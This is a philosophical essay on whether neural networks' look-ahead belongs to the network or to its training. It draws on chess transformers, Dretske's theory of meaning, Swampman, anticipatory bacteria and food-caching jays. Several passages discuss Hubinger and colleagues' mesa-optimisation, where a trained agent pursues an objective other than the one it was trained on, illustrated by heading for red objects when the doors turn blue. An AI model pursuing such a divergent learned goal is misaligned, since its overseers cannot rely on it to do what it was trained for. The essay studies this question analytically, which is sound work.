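Some real systems are close to Block's machine. Many chess programs play their first moves from an opening book, a list of positions with a recommended move for each. A language model that reproduces a famous couplet from its training text does something similar, and the foresight that went into the rhyme was the poet's.

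A harder case is the chess network trained on evaluations from Stockfish. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took about 530 million positions from 10 million human games. For every legal move in every position, Stockfish searched for a twentieth of a second and estimated the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, the program uses the network to evaluate each legal move and makes the one with the best prediction. It never tries out a sequence of moves on an internal board.

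In fast games on the website Lichess, the network achieved a rating of 2,895 against human opponents, which is grandmaster level. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which the difference d between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's average score per game, with a draw counting as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Against other programs on Lichess, the network's rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people tend to resign in lost positions where programs play on, that programs may be better at punishing the network's occasional tactical mistakes, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. They also held a tournament among programs, where ratings are easier to compare:

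| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on Stockfish's estimates | 2,299 | not tested |
| Stockfish, a twentieth of a second per move considered | not tested | 2,711 |
| AlphaZero | 1,777 or 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 or 2,418 | 2,858 |

Leela is modelled on AlphaZero. Each has two ratings without search because it can choose moves either by its network's preference among moves or by the network's estimate of who is winning. By the rating formula, Stockfish would score about 91% against the network that learned from it. So the network acquired much, but not all, of Stockfish's strength, and Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether a larger network would close the gap.

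It can't have done this by storing answers. Only 1.33% of the positions in a set of 10,000 puzzles had appeared in its training, but it found the entire solution to 95.4% of the puzzles. The network is also too small to store all the answers. Each estimate was one of 128 grades, which takes 7 bits to store, so the full list of estimates would take about 107 billion bits even without the positions. At 32 bits per weight, the network's weights hold fewer than 9 billion bits.

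Stockfish had not searched most of the puzzle positions to train the network, so the network could not have borrowed foresight about them. But this doesn't show that the network looks ahead, since it may only recognise promising kinds of position. Ruoss and colleagues did not look inside it for representations of future moves, but they did compare smaller networks that had the same number of weights arranged in different numbers of layers. This comparison is relevant because a network might carry out one step of a search in each layer. Networks with 16 layers solved 81% of puzzles and those with two layers solved 55%. However, the four-layer version solved only 41% and the 32-layer version did no better than the 16-layer one, so this is weak evidence for a layer-by-layer search.

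The network can fail to finish games it is winning easily. Ruoss and colleagues recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether it was three moves away or ten, so the network can't reliably tell a quick win from a slow one. In one game, a smaller version passed over a mate in three and played a move that left a mate in five. The slower mate would still win if the network followed it through, but it considers every position afresh and may switch to another winning line at the next move. It sometimes drew or even lost games this way, and the researchers had to let Stockfish choose when several moves all looked certain to win.

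Stockfish had found the whole path to mate, but the training data included only its evaluation that the position was won. If the network does have plans of its own, they don't last from one move to the next.

### Chess without memorised openings

Dennett discussed former world chess champion Bobby Fischer's proposal to start games with the back-row pieces in random order, the same for both sides. Memorised openings would then be almost useless, and players would have to do more of the work during the game. Dennett thought it unclear whether people or computers would suffer more, since that would depend on which relied more on rote memory.

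Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tried this with a network of the same size, trained to predict Stockfish's top move. In Fischer's starting positions, 96% of the network's moves were legal, although nothing in the program restricted it to legal moves. It chose Stockfish's top move 23% of the time, compared with 56% in ordinary positions. These figures exaggerate the decline in its play, because a starting position usually offers many moves of about equal value. The network chose one of Stockfish's top ten moves 89% of the time, compared with 94% in ordinary positions. In complete games of Fischer's version, it was weaker than programs that search, but the gap was smaller against Lichess users.

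They had also removed from the training data every position that can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, such as a position with three white queens. The network still solved 55% of puzzles with such positions, compared with 59% of ordinary puzzles. But on artificial boards with up to fifteen white knights, it found Stockfish's top move only 2% of the time. Its knowledge is much more general than a list of answers, but it does not extend to every possible board.

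### Work that happens at run time

Leela's network is further along Dennett's scale because it works out some of the later moves for the current position, even though it learned how to do so from the search used in training. The Sokoban agent is further along still, because it builds a route for each new level and does better when given extra steps to work on the route.

Comparing Leela's network with and without its usual search shows how much the additional work at run time contributes, because the weights are the same in both conditions. A search of 400 trial continuations raises the rating from 2,292 or 2,418 to 2,858. Even from the higher starting figure, the gain is 440 points, and a player with that advantage scores about 93% on average. What training put into the weights was not enough to choose these better moves without the search.

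Reasoning models do something similar in language. Developers train these language models, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out their working before they answer, so they can try an approach, detect that it fails and start again. They generally do better on difficult problems when they have room for more working, although their weights don't change. Unlike the chess network that discards its plan after every move, a reasoning model can write a plan down and return to it.

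Some simple arithmetic shows why more working can help. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem at each attempt and can always recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the problem within n attempts is

chance of success = 1 − 0.8^n

If a trained model has a 20% chance of success at each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 89%. The extra 69 percentage points can't be credited to the work at run time alone, because the size of the gain depends on what the model has already learned. If worse training had left the model with a 0.1% chance at each attempt, ten attempts would raise its chance of success only to about 1%, so the same extra work would add less than one point.

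So we can't generally divide the credit into a share for training and a share for the network, any more than we can say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. But without the extra work, the better-trained model would usually have failed. In that sense, a solution it finds on the tenth attempt is a product of its own search.

Only some of this search is foresight. A model looks ahead when it represents what would follow from a step and chooses the step for that reason. A model that checks its addition does more work at run time, but it isn't acting because of a represented future.

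### Knowledge that is neither a stored answer nor a search

Dennett's scale works best at its ends. In between, a system may solve a new problem quickly because it has general knowledge, and it is hard to tell how much of the search was done before the system started on the problem.

Suppose three people are asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One remembers that the answer is 5,050, and another adds up all the numbers. The third uses the formula n(n + 1)/2, multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result. The third person does hardly any work, but has not stored the answer and could just as easily find the sum of the numbers up to 3,417. Somebody else discovered the formula long ago, without needing to work out this particular sum.

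Someone who uses a formula to sum a hundred numbers may well understand the problem better than someone who adds them one by one, especially if they can explain why the formula works. That is a reason not to give credit only for the work done at the time. Similarly, a chess master may see at once a move that a beginner finds only after examining dozens of lines, and it would be odd to conclude that the move is less the master's own.

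Compressed knowledge can also replace look-ahead where look-ahead is difficult. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) describes a position where a player can avoid losing only by setting up a fortress, a defence that the stronger side can never break through. A search can't easily confirm that a fortress will hold, because it would have to rule out every attempt to break through, however long. Their network found the right move without search and correctly judged the position a draw. That judgement is about the future, but the network may have reached it by recognising a type of position, without representing any of the moves to come.

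Human experts depend on such knowledge too. Dennett emphasised that Kasparov benefited from hundreds of thousands of person-years of other people's work on chess, which reached him through coaches, books and opponents. It allowed him to ignore many continuations that Deep Blue had to examine one by one. Deep Blue also relied on work its designers had done beforehand, so others had partly calculated the risks that both players took. If benefiting from so much earlier work makes a player's foresight borrowed, then Kasparov's was borrowed too.

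Dennett also described Kasparov's brain as a massively parallel search engine. He argued that nobody knew how Kasparov found his moves, so nobody had evidence that his methods were entirely unlike Deep Blue's. But that ignorance also leaves Dennett's own description with little support. The point about inherited knowledge doesn't depend on this description, because Kasparov relied on earlier work whether he searched for his moves or recognised them.

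Kasparov and a network do seem to have acquired their knowledge differently. He chose to study the books and played the games himself, whereas an outside procedure adjusted the network's weights. Dretske's criterion is whether a system acquired its abilities by learning, so the next question is whether training counts as learning by the network itself.

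## Is training the network's own learning, or something done to it?

The American philosopher Fred Dretske (1932–2013) held that an animal has its own reason for a behaviour only if it learned that behaviour. On this view, the cuckoo chick has no reason for clearing the nest, because it hatched with the wiring for it. A rat that has learned to press a lever when a light comes on has at least a simple reason. A trained network acquired its look-ahead through what engineers call learning, but a separate program carried out that process by changing the network's weights.

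### Two kinds of cause

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske tried to show how beliefs can explain what people do if nerves and muscles already explain every movement. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) summarises his answer, which depends on a distinction between two kinds of cause. In its example, a friend's garage door opens as the day gets warmer. The warmth bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the door's motor. This is the triggering cause, which explains why the door opened at that moment.

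A structuring cause explains why a system is wired so that a given trigger produces a given behaviour. If a friend's thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace, the trigger doesn't explain why. The friend may have found that an open door cools the house, or may want to let the dog out in warm weather, or somebody may have wired it up as a joke. Whichever of these is true is the structuring cause.

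Claude 3.5 Haiku prepared to end a line with "rabbit" after a first line about grabbing a carrot. That first line was the trigger. The structuring cause is whatever set the weights so that such a line activates a rhyming word, which then influences the rest of the sentence.

### How learning can give a state its meaning

Dretske's theory of meaning starts with indication, which is a strong correlation between two things. A wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew vigorously in its fifth year. If the tree stood in a dry place, the ring also indicates that it rained a lot that year. A ring can't indicate something false, because it indicates whatever it is correlated with.

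According to Dretske, a state represents something only if it has the function of indicating that thing. The strip in a thermostat has the function of indicating temperature because an engineer connected it to the circuit to do that, so its meaning derives from the engineer's purposes. Dretske wanted an example in which nobody assigns the function, and he found one in animals that learn from rewards.

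When a rat's training begins, some state of its brain already indicates that a light is on, but this state doesn't make the rat press a lever. The rat eventually happens to press the lever while the light is on and gets food. Pressing it in the dark produces nothing. With repetition, the brain state gradually comes to control the pressing, which it would not have done if the food had depended on a buzzer instead. So the fact that the state indicates the light is part of the structuring cause of the rat's behaviour. From then on, Dretske held, the state has the function of indicating the light and counts as a simple belief, which he thought of as a map that the animal steers by.

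Inherited wiring doesn't meet this condition. Dretske told Dennett in correspondence that he didn't think there were any innate concepts or beliefs, and that reasons explain only behaviour that an individual has learned in its own lifetime. Commenting on Dennett's imaginary robot that protects a sleeper for centuries, he thought we could create "an artifact that acquired original intentionality", but not one that had it from the moment of its creation. However well the engineers had anticipated the robot's surroundings, the functions they built in would only be assigned. But the robot could learn in its first days or years of service, and some of its states could then acquire functions that nobody had assigned.

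A network starts with random weights and acquires nearly all its abilities in training, so it looks like the kind of artefact Dretske had in mind. Suppose a network trains on rhyming couplets, and one of its states at the line break correlates with the upcoming rhyme word. If using this state to predict the second line lowers the loss, gradient descent strengthens the connections that use it. If the network trained on unrhymed verse instead, the state would not correlate with the upcoming word, and using it would not lower the loss in this way. So, as with the rat, the state gains its influence because of what it indicates.

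Unlike the rat's light, which is already on, the rhyme word is still to come. This hardly matters in training, because the text already contains the word and a state can correlate with it. At run time, however, the second line doesn't exist until the network writes it, and the state helps produce the word it stands for. The state then works more like an intention than a belief about what is there. But training still recruited it because it correlated with the word, so Dretske's account can explain why it has this influence.

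### When does learning stop?

A state represents something only if it can also misrepresent it, and this caused trouble for Dretske. Suppose that during the rat's training a reflection from a passing trolley sometimes produces the same brain state as the light. We could say either that the rat mistakes the reflection for the light, or that the state is coming to indicate "light or reflection", in which case the rat makes no mistake. To avoid this ambiguity, Dretske allowed for error only after the learning period, when the state's meaning is fixed.

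Fodor objected that any line between the two periods would be arbitrary. He asked whether a whistle blows to announce that practice is over and the animal's performance now counts, but there is no such moment for a rat.

When a network's weights are frozen, its developers know exactly which adjustment was the last, so its training has a clear end. Training often ends more than once, because developers train a model first to predict text, then to follow instructions and perhaps then by reinforcement learning, and they can resume training later. But at any time it is clear which training produced the current weights, so this part of Fodor's objection does not apply.

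Even when learning has a clear end, that doesn't settle what a state has learned to indicate. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. All the doors in its training are red, so an agent that looks for doors and one that looks for red things would earn the same reward. Suppose the agent's weights are then frozen and it enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects. If it heads for a red object, it may have mistaken the object for a door, or it may have been looking for red things all along. The rewards it received in training fit both descriptions equally well.

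The same uncertainty affects rhymes, because in rhyming text the sound at the end of the first line is correlated with the rhyme word that comes later. The training history may not show which of the two led gradient descent to recruit a state, so researchers still need to intervene on the state to find out what it does now.

Dennett had a more general reason to doubt that learning fixes meaning for good. The panda's "thumb" began as a wrist bone, and an inherited state can likewise come to mean something new to an animal's descendants in a new environment. He thought the same was true of learned states, and that their meaning could always change.

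### Admission and teaching

Dennett also argued that if learning can give a state its meaning, natural selection can too. Trial and error connected a state in the rat to pressing a lever, just as it connected a state in the cuckoo's ancestors to pushing eggs over many generations. Dennett saw no reason why a change over a species' lifetime should matter less than one over an individual's.

Dennett's earlier work on learning led up to this comparison. In a 1974 talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he claimed that any complete theory of psychology must use some version of the Law of Effect, the principle that, roughly, animals repeat actions that lead to reward. Natural selection follows a similar pattern, with offspring in place of reward. If Dennett is right, the meaning of a network's states depends little on whether training is more like learning or more like evolution.

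Dretske could reply with a distinction from Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984). Sober imagined a classroom in which every child can read at a certain level. Perhaps the school admitted only children who could already do so. That would explain why the room contains only readers, but not why any particular child in it can read, since each would have been able to read even if the school had admitted everyone. To explain a particular child's ability, we need to know that child's own history, such as the lessons the child had.

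Sober thought that natural selection was like the admission test. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, retells his argument with an animal that has two offspring, a female with a useful new trait and a male without it. The male dies, and the female has a daughter with the same trait. The daughter has it because a mutation produced it in her mother and she inherited it. Her uncle's death made no difference, because she would have had the trait even if he had lived.

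The philosopher Karen Neander accepted this for a single round of selection but not for selection over many rounds, because earlier rounds affect which new variants are likely to appear. For example, suppose that 10,000 birds hatch in each generation and ten of them have trait A. Suppose also that a mutation for trait B, which is useful only to birds with A, occurs once in 100,000 births. The mutation will occur in a bird with A about once in 10,000 generations. Once selection has spread A to the whole population, this will happen about once in ten generations. So selection for A helps explain how the combination of A and B arose, as well as why it survived.

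This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that selection only destroys, but Sober's claim is narrower. *What selection can and cannot explain* (Helgeson, 2013) describes Sober as denying that selection can explain why an organism has its traits as opposed to "the very same individual having different traits". Helgeson argues that Nanay's criticism of Sober, made in a separate article, does not address this position. In the example, without selection for A, the bird with both traits would probably never have existed, rather than existing but lacking B.

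Gradient descent changes the traits of a single individual. The network had random weights at the start of training and didn't look ahead, but later it did. Its training therefore explains why this network looks ahead when it once did not. In this respect, training is like teaching a child to read.

Engineers could also produce a network by something like an admission test. The toy network learned to multiply by 3 by adjusting its one weight in small steps. An engineer could instead make a thousand such networks with random weights between 0 and 6 and keep the best one. Its weight would typically be within a few thousandths of 3, but that weight would never have changed. Developers may combine the two methods by training several versions of a model and releasing the best. Their choice explains why people are using that version rather than another, but its abilities still come from training.

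Nanay lists Dretske among those on Sober's side of this debate, and the distinction gives Dretske a principled way to treat rats and cuckoos differently. The rat changed during its training, whereas no cuckoo had to change for cuckoos to become better at clearing nests. But the distinction doesn't show that a reason is an individual's own only if it comes from a change in that individual. Dretske needs a further argument for that, and Dennett would reject it.

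### Does a designer's work explain what a state is for?

Nanay mainly argues against Dennett's claim that our intentionality derives from natural selection just as a computer's derives from its programmer. The claim requires that natural selection can explain what minds are for, which Sober's argument makes controversial. Nanay adds a second objection that would hold even if Sober were wrong.

Nanay points out that many things help to explain a trait without being what the trait derives from. His shirt was white partly because he hadn't dripped coffee on it that morning, but nobody would say its colour derived from his care with the coffee. He says that when people call a computer's intentionality derived, they mean that the programmer's work is sufficient to explain what the computer is supposed to do. Similarly, a corkscrew is for opening bottles because somebody designed it, or corkscrews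 of its type, to open them.

With a heart, the explanation is less direct. Natural selection acted on the hearts of ancestors, so it explains what my heart is for only if mine is the same type of thing as theirs. Nanay considers three ways to decide this:

- If we say that hearts are whatever has the function of pumping blood, we assume the function that we set out to explain.
- If we go by shape, we have to group a fish's heart, which has a single auricle, with our own, and a malformed heart is still a heart.
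- If we go by descent, an eagle's wing is the same type of thing as the foreleg of an ancient amphibian. We could count only recent ancestors, but Nanay argues that we can't say what counts as recent without again relying on function.

He concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense that ours is not. Explaining hearts may not require such a definition, since biologists classify hearts well enough without one, but his test for derived purposes is useful either way. The developers of a language model designed it to predict text, which is enough to explain what the whole network is for. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carry the rhyme to the line break. Nobody designed them to do this, so an explanation of what they are for also has to include the training text and how the weights changed in response to it.

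The developers chose the text and the training method, but that doesn't mean they designed the function of the heads, just as parents who choose a school don't design what their child learns there. Nanay stresses that his argument doesn't show that computers can't think. He finds it more and more promising to argue that their intentionality isn't derived, because some successful systems acquire impressive abilities without built-in routines.

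### Where a network differs from a pupil

Engineers choose the loss, just as an experimenter decides when a rat gets food. But food is good for the rat whatever the experimenter wants, while a low loss doesn't benefit the network in this way. The difference matters if we ask whether anything is at stake for the network, as Rouse does about animals. It matters less to Dretske's argument, because what the rat learned could still be its own even though its hunger came from natural selection.

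Another difference is that a rat's brain changes its own connections when it learns, while a separate program calculates the slopes and changes a network's weights during training. The program works from the network's own activity, so the corrections depend on that particular network's errors. But no part of the trained network makes these corrections, and developers can remove the program once training ends.

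The best reason for saying that training is done to the network is that something outside the network makes all the changes. Suppose a surgeon rewires a violinist's nerves every night to correct that day's mistakes, and after a year the violinist plays beautifully. We might hesitate to say that the violinist had learned to play, since the surgeon made all the changes. But when the violinist performs, we would hardly say that the surgeon is playing. So even if training is not the network's own learning, the resulting ability can still be the network's own.

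A third difference is that the network doesn't act when it trains on text, because its predictions don't affect what comes next. But animals can learn this way too. In Pavlov's experiments on classical conditioning, a dog received meat powder after a bell rang, no matter what the dog did. The rat's training is operant conditioning, because the food depends on the rat's action. Lockery and Stich argue that Dretske's account applies to both, since in both an internal state gains control over behaviour because of what it indicates. Training on text resembles classical conditioning, while reinforcement learning, which produced the Sokoban agent, resembles operant conditioning.

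Lockery and Stich think Dretske's account fits what biologists know about conditioning, even in invertebrates, but is a poor model of human thought. If they are right, a network could meet Dretske's condition and still have little in common with a person who has reasons. Its states would have their own meaning in the sense that a conditioned animal's states do.

Developers also copy the finished weights to many machines, which has no real counterpart in animals. The copy that answers a particular user may never have gone through training. If only the thing that did the learning could have foresight, the original would have it and the copies would not, even though they all compute the same thing. It is also hard to say which machine holds the original, because engineers save the weights during training and can continue on different machines. It therefore makes more sense to identify the network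 with its weights and structure, much as we identify a poem with its words and not with a sheet of paper. On this view, all the copies share the same training history.

If a copy can share the history of the network it came from, Dennett could ask why a cuckoo chick can't share its ancestors' history in the same way. One answer is that the original network changed in training before anyone copied it, whereas no cuckoo ever learned to clear a nest and passed on the skill.

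### Two networks with the same weights

In 1987, the American philosopher Donald Davidson used a thought experiment to ask whether history matters at all. Davidson is standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, called Swampman, goes home and seems to greet Davidson's friends. Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise these friends, because it has never met them, and that it means nothing by its words, because it never learned them. Some philosophers conclude from such cases that a theory of meaning shouldn't depend so heavily on history.

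In the same case for networks, a random number generator happens to produce exactly the weights that another network acquired in training. This will never happen with a language model. Even the small version of GPT-2 has 124 million weights, and at 16 bits each, the chance of matching them all is about 1 in 2 to the power of 2 billion. But with the toy network, an engineer could type in the number 3.

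If one of the networks prepares for "rabbit" when it reads about the carrot, so does the other. Every probe and intervention gives the same result in both. Yet on Dretske's theory, the random network's states represent nothing, because no learning recruited them. The network also has no free-floating rationale for looking ahead. Preparing a rhyme improves its lines, but this fact played no part in producing the network.

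In Dretske's terms, the two networks have the same triggering causes and differ only in their structuring causes. In both, the first line activates the same state, which influences the same words, so the preparation for "rabbit" is part of why each network wrote "like" in the middle of its line. But one network has a mechanism that prepares rhymes because of training, while the other has it by chance.

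Those who deny that the random network has foresight have to accept that examining a network's internal workings could never establish that it has foresight. They also have to say what would change if the random network were then trained. If its weights are already so good that the slopes are close to zero, training will hardly change them. The network would gain a history of training but still write the same lines by the same mechanism, and it is hard to see why its preparation for "rabbit" should become foresight only then.

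If the random network does have foresight, that foresight can't belong to its training, because the network was never trained. The trained network has the same mechanism, so we don't need to credit its foresight to training either. Training still explains how the trained network came to have the mechanism.

### What a network is for and what it pursues

Some philosophers have applied theories on which meaning depends partly on history to language models. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière propose that a language model's internal states can be about things in the world, particularly if developers have trained it further on people's judgements of its answers. They argue that such a model has the causal and historical relations to the world that meaning requires. Patrick Butlin, in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), is more sceptical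 about models that only predict text. He argues that they can't represent the objects the text describes, because all their tasks are linguistic, whereas chatbots may have tasks that concern the wider world.

Even if Butlin is right, a model that only predicts text could still look ahead. A rhyme word is a piece of language, and such a model is trained to predict words. Its state for "rabbit" could represent the coming word without representing the animal.

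Hubinger and colleagues instead classify a system by what it does internally, not by where it came from. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. In their terms, a bottle cap has the purpose of keeping water in the bottle, but it has no goal. It isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

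A training method such as gradient descent is an optimiser, because it searches for weights that lower the loss. It may produce a network that is also an optimiser, which Hubinger and colleagues call mesa-optimisation. They compare it to human evolution, which produced brains that make plans, sometimes plans to have no children. Similarly, a network's own objective may differ from the one its training rewarded. After training, only the network's own objective directly affects what it does.

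On this definition, if two networks have identical weights, either both are optimisers or neither is. But a network can look ahead without meeting the definition. The Sokoban agent's choice among competing routes is a kind of search, but the activity that selects a route doesn't represent what makes that route better, so the agent seems to lack an explicit objective. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether a system needs to search to have a coherent objective.

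The two approaches can both be right, because one explains what a mechanism is for and the other describes what the system pursues. These would differ if the agent trained on red doors planned a route past a blue door to a red object. The agent would be able to plan routes because doing so had helped it reach doors during training. But its goal would be to reach the red object, which was not the purpose of its training, so it would be odd to attribute the foresight in this plan to training.

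## Who adjusts when looking ahead stops paying?

An agent that learned in training to head for red doors may go on heading for red things after someone repaints the doors blue, because its weights are frozen. By contrast, a rat that no longer gets food by pressing a lever presses it less often and eventually gives up. Dretske asked how a system acquired its behaviour. Another test of ownership is to change the link between a present act and its later result and see what adjusts. If the individual changes its behaviour, it keeps its own preparations in line with the future. If the behaviour changes only after more selection or training, we have a reason to credit the look-ahead to the process that built the individual.

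### Bacteria that prepare for the gut

When the bacterium *Escherichia coli* enters a mammal's mouth, it quickly warms to 37 °C, and it then reaches the gut, where there is little oxygen. Warming is therefore a sign that oxygen levels are about to fall, and in 2008 biologists reported that the bacteria respond to it as such a sign. They grew the bacteria in vessels that let them change temperature and oxygen separately, and measured gene activity. When they raised the temperature from 25 to 37 °C, genes for using oxygen became less active, even though the vessel still contained plenty of oxygen.

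Across all the genes, the responses to warming and to losing oxygen had a correlation of 0.39, where 1 would mean the same pattern and 0 no relation. The responses to ultraviolet light and to losing oxygen had a correlation of −0.06, so the similarity between warming and oxygen loss was not just a general reaction to stress. The free-floating rationale for the early shutdown is that a bacterium that starts to change over when it warms up is ready when it loses oxygen.

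The biologists then reversed the link. They raised the oxygen 40 minutes after each warming and removed it 40 minutes after each cooling, so the bacteria shut down their oxygen machinery just before they needed it. In fewer than a hundred generations, the bacteria's growth rate in warm, oxygen-rich conditions rose by more than 50%. Their advantage over the original strain was greatest just after the oxygen came back. Sixteen minutes after warming, the correlation between the response to warming and the response to losing oxygen was 0.53 in the original strain and 0.19 in the evolved one. After 44 minutes, the figures were 0.39 and 0.06.

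The biologists called the original link a form of associative learning, but it was the lineage that learned and unlearned it. Bacteria that prepared less for a loss of oxygen left more descendants. The experiment did not test whether any single bacterium weakened its own response, and a bacterium would have had little time to do so, since *E. coli* can divide in less than an hour. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli* argues that because bacteria have no neurons, they should acquire anticipation mainly through genetic or epigenetic changes. Epigenetic changes alter how a cell uses its genes without altering the genes. A cell can sometimes pass these changes on when it divides, so they could make it harder to distinguish an individual's adjustment from its lineage's.

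Selection can also produce a new link of this kind. Mahilkar, Venkataraman and colleagues (2022) grew *E. coli* for about 850 generations in surroundings that alternated between a sugar and a poison, to find out when anticipation evolves (*Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli*).

Sometimes neither the individual nor its ancestry is the obvious thing to credit with foresight. *Trusting the hand that feeds* describes simulated microbes that evolved under a regular feeding schedule. In some cases no single microbe anticipated the next delivery, but the population rose and fell in time with the schedule.

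### Jays that store food for breakfast

Western scrub-jays hide food and come back for it later. *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* (Yong, 2008) describes how Caroline Raby and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tested whether the birds are planning for the next day when they hide food. They kept eight jays in cages with three rooms in a row. The birds went without food overnight and spent two hours of each morning in one of the end rooms. One end room always contained breakfast and the other never did. In the evenings the jays ate powdered pine nuts, which they couldn't store.

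After three mornings in each end room, the jays received whole pine nuts one evening and could hide them in either. They hid three times as many in the room where they had been given no breakfast as in the other. Natural selection can't have prepared them for those particular rooms, so each bird must have used what it experienced that week.

The jays might only have learned to associate one room with hunger, so in a second experiment the researchers served breakfast in both rooms, peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. According to Science News' *Bird Plans*, the jays then put more of each food in the room that had lacked it.

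These results persuaded many people that jays plan, but Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, discuss two explanations that involve no thought of the future. The first is that a jay that recovers food when it needs it may remember hiding it in that place, and so become more inclined to hide food there again. This could explain experiments in which the birds hid and recovered food several times, but Raby's jays had only one chance to hide anything. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested the second explanation, that jays tend to store a food wherever they have found little of it before. This would spread their supplies and protect them from thieves, and it requires only memory.

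Amodio and colleagues designed an experiment in which planning and Shettleworth's explanation lead to opposite predictions. A jay visits rooms A, B and C in turn, one a day, while the food alternates daily between peanuts and macadamia nuts. In room A it finds peanuts on day 1, macadamia nuts on day 4 and peanuts on day 7. If the pattern continues, room A will have macadamia nuts on day 10, so a jay that plans should store peanuts there. A jay that makes up for past scarcity should store macadamia nuts, which it has found there only once.

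The birds did neither. The researchers compared 13 statistical models, and the best, with a probability of 99.7%, was one in which each jay had its own favourite food and the room made no difference. A simpler version of the experiment, in which the birds found either food or none, didn't support either explanation. But this is weak evidence against planning, because only six birds completed the first version, and one of them stored nothing and another stored a single nut. They were also Eurasian jays, a different species from the birds Raby tested.

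Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, simulated 28 published experiments. Their simulated birds learn by association and never imagine the future. A bird that feels hungry near a possible hiding place gradually becomes more inclined to store food there, which is how the model accounts for experiments like Raby's. The model reproduced the main statistical results about half the time with as many simulated birds as real ones, and 85–90% of the time with ten times as many. A rival model that replayed remembered events before each choice did no better, so we can't tell from these experiments whether jays plan.

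We can see that the individual bird adjusts without settling that question. One of the simulated experiments shows this particularly clearly. Real jays could hide worms in tray A but not in tray B, which was covered. For half the birds, the experimenters secretly moved the hidden worms to tray B before uncovering that tray the next day. After two rounds of this, the jays could choose between the trays. Those whose worms had been moved now preferred to hide food in tray B, while the others still preferred tray A. There were only four birds in each group, but the change took days and didn't require a new generation.

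A jay, however, adjusts only some of its storing behavior. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* notes that these birds go on storing food even when they get nothing back. In other experiments, they cut back on storing foods or using places that brought no reward, but only if they had an alternative. So the individual bird works out what to store and where, but its urge to store food seems to come from natural selection.

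### A formal version of the test

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turned a test of this kind into a definition. An agent, in their account, is a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. They based this on Dennett's idea that agents are "moved by reasons". A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

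Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left gives it a chance of 0.30. If someone changes q to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has detected the change should go left. If p also falls to 0.25, right becomes the better choice again. A mouse that still goes right after both changes may therefore be flexible. The test works only if the change affects which action is best and the system can detect the change.

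Kenton and colleagues add a second check that cuts the link between the mouse's choice and its effects. Suppose a machine carries the mouse to a random side, whichever side the mouse chooses. If the mouse chooses a side in order to get the cheese, moving the cheese should then have no influence on its choice. If the choice still follows the cheese, the mouse is merely reacting to it.

Now put a small network in the mouse's place. Training in the original setting teaches it always to go right, and its weights are then frozen. Compare this network with one that engineers retrain for each new setting, and with a third network that has frozen weights but receives a record of where the cheese was last time, and goes there. The chances of getting the cheese are as follows:

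| Network | Original setting | Cheese usually on the left (q = 0.1) | Mouse usually slips (p = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, always goes right | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Retrained for each setting | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Frozen, goes where the cheese last was | 66% | 66% | 34% |

The network that always goes right is not an agent under this definition, but the network together with its training is. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems that engineers train by reinforcement learning and then freeze. They make a similar point about a thermostat, which would carry on as before if its heater started to cool the room, although designers who knew about such a heater would have built a different thermostat. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

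The network with the record is harder to classify. It adjusts when the cheese moves, even though its weights stay the same. It doesn't adjust to the ice, so whether it passes may depend on which change we try.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a related objection. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* treats some variables as settings that govern how the world works and others as ordinary events, but it does not define the difference. We can write the same causal model either way, and the procedure finds an agent in one version but not in the other.

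When the cheese moves, the network with the record changes how it usually behaves in a given setting, but the rule that leads from the record to a choice never changes. Either can correctly be called its policy, so whether its policy changes depends on which one is meant. It is therefore more informative to say which change a system adjusts to, and how, than to ask only whether it is an agent.

### Adjusting while the weights stay fixed

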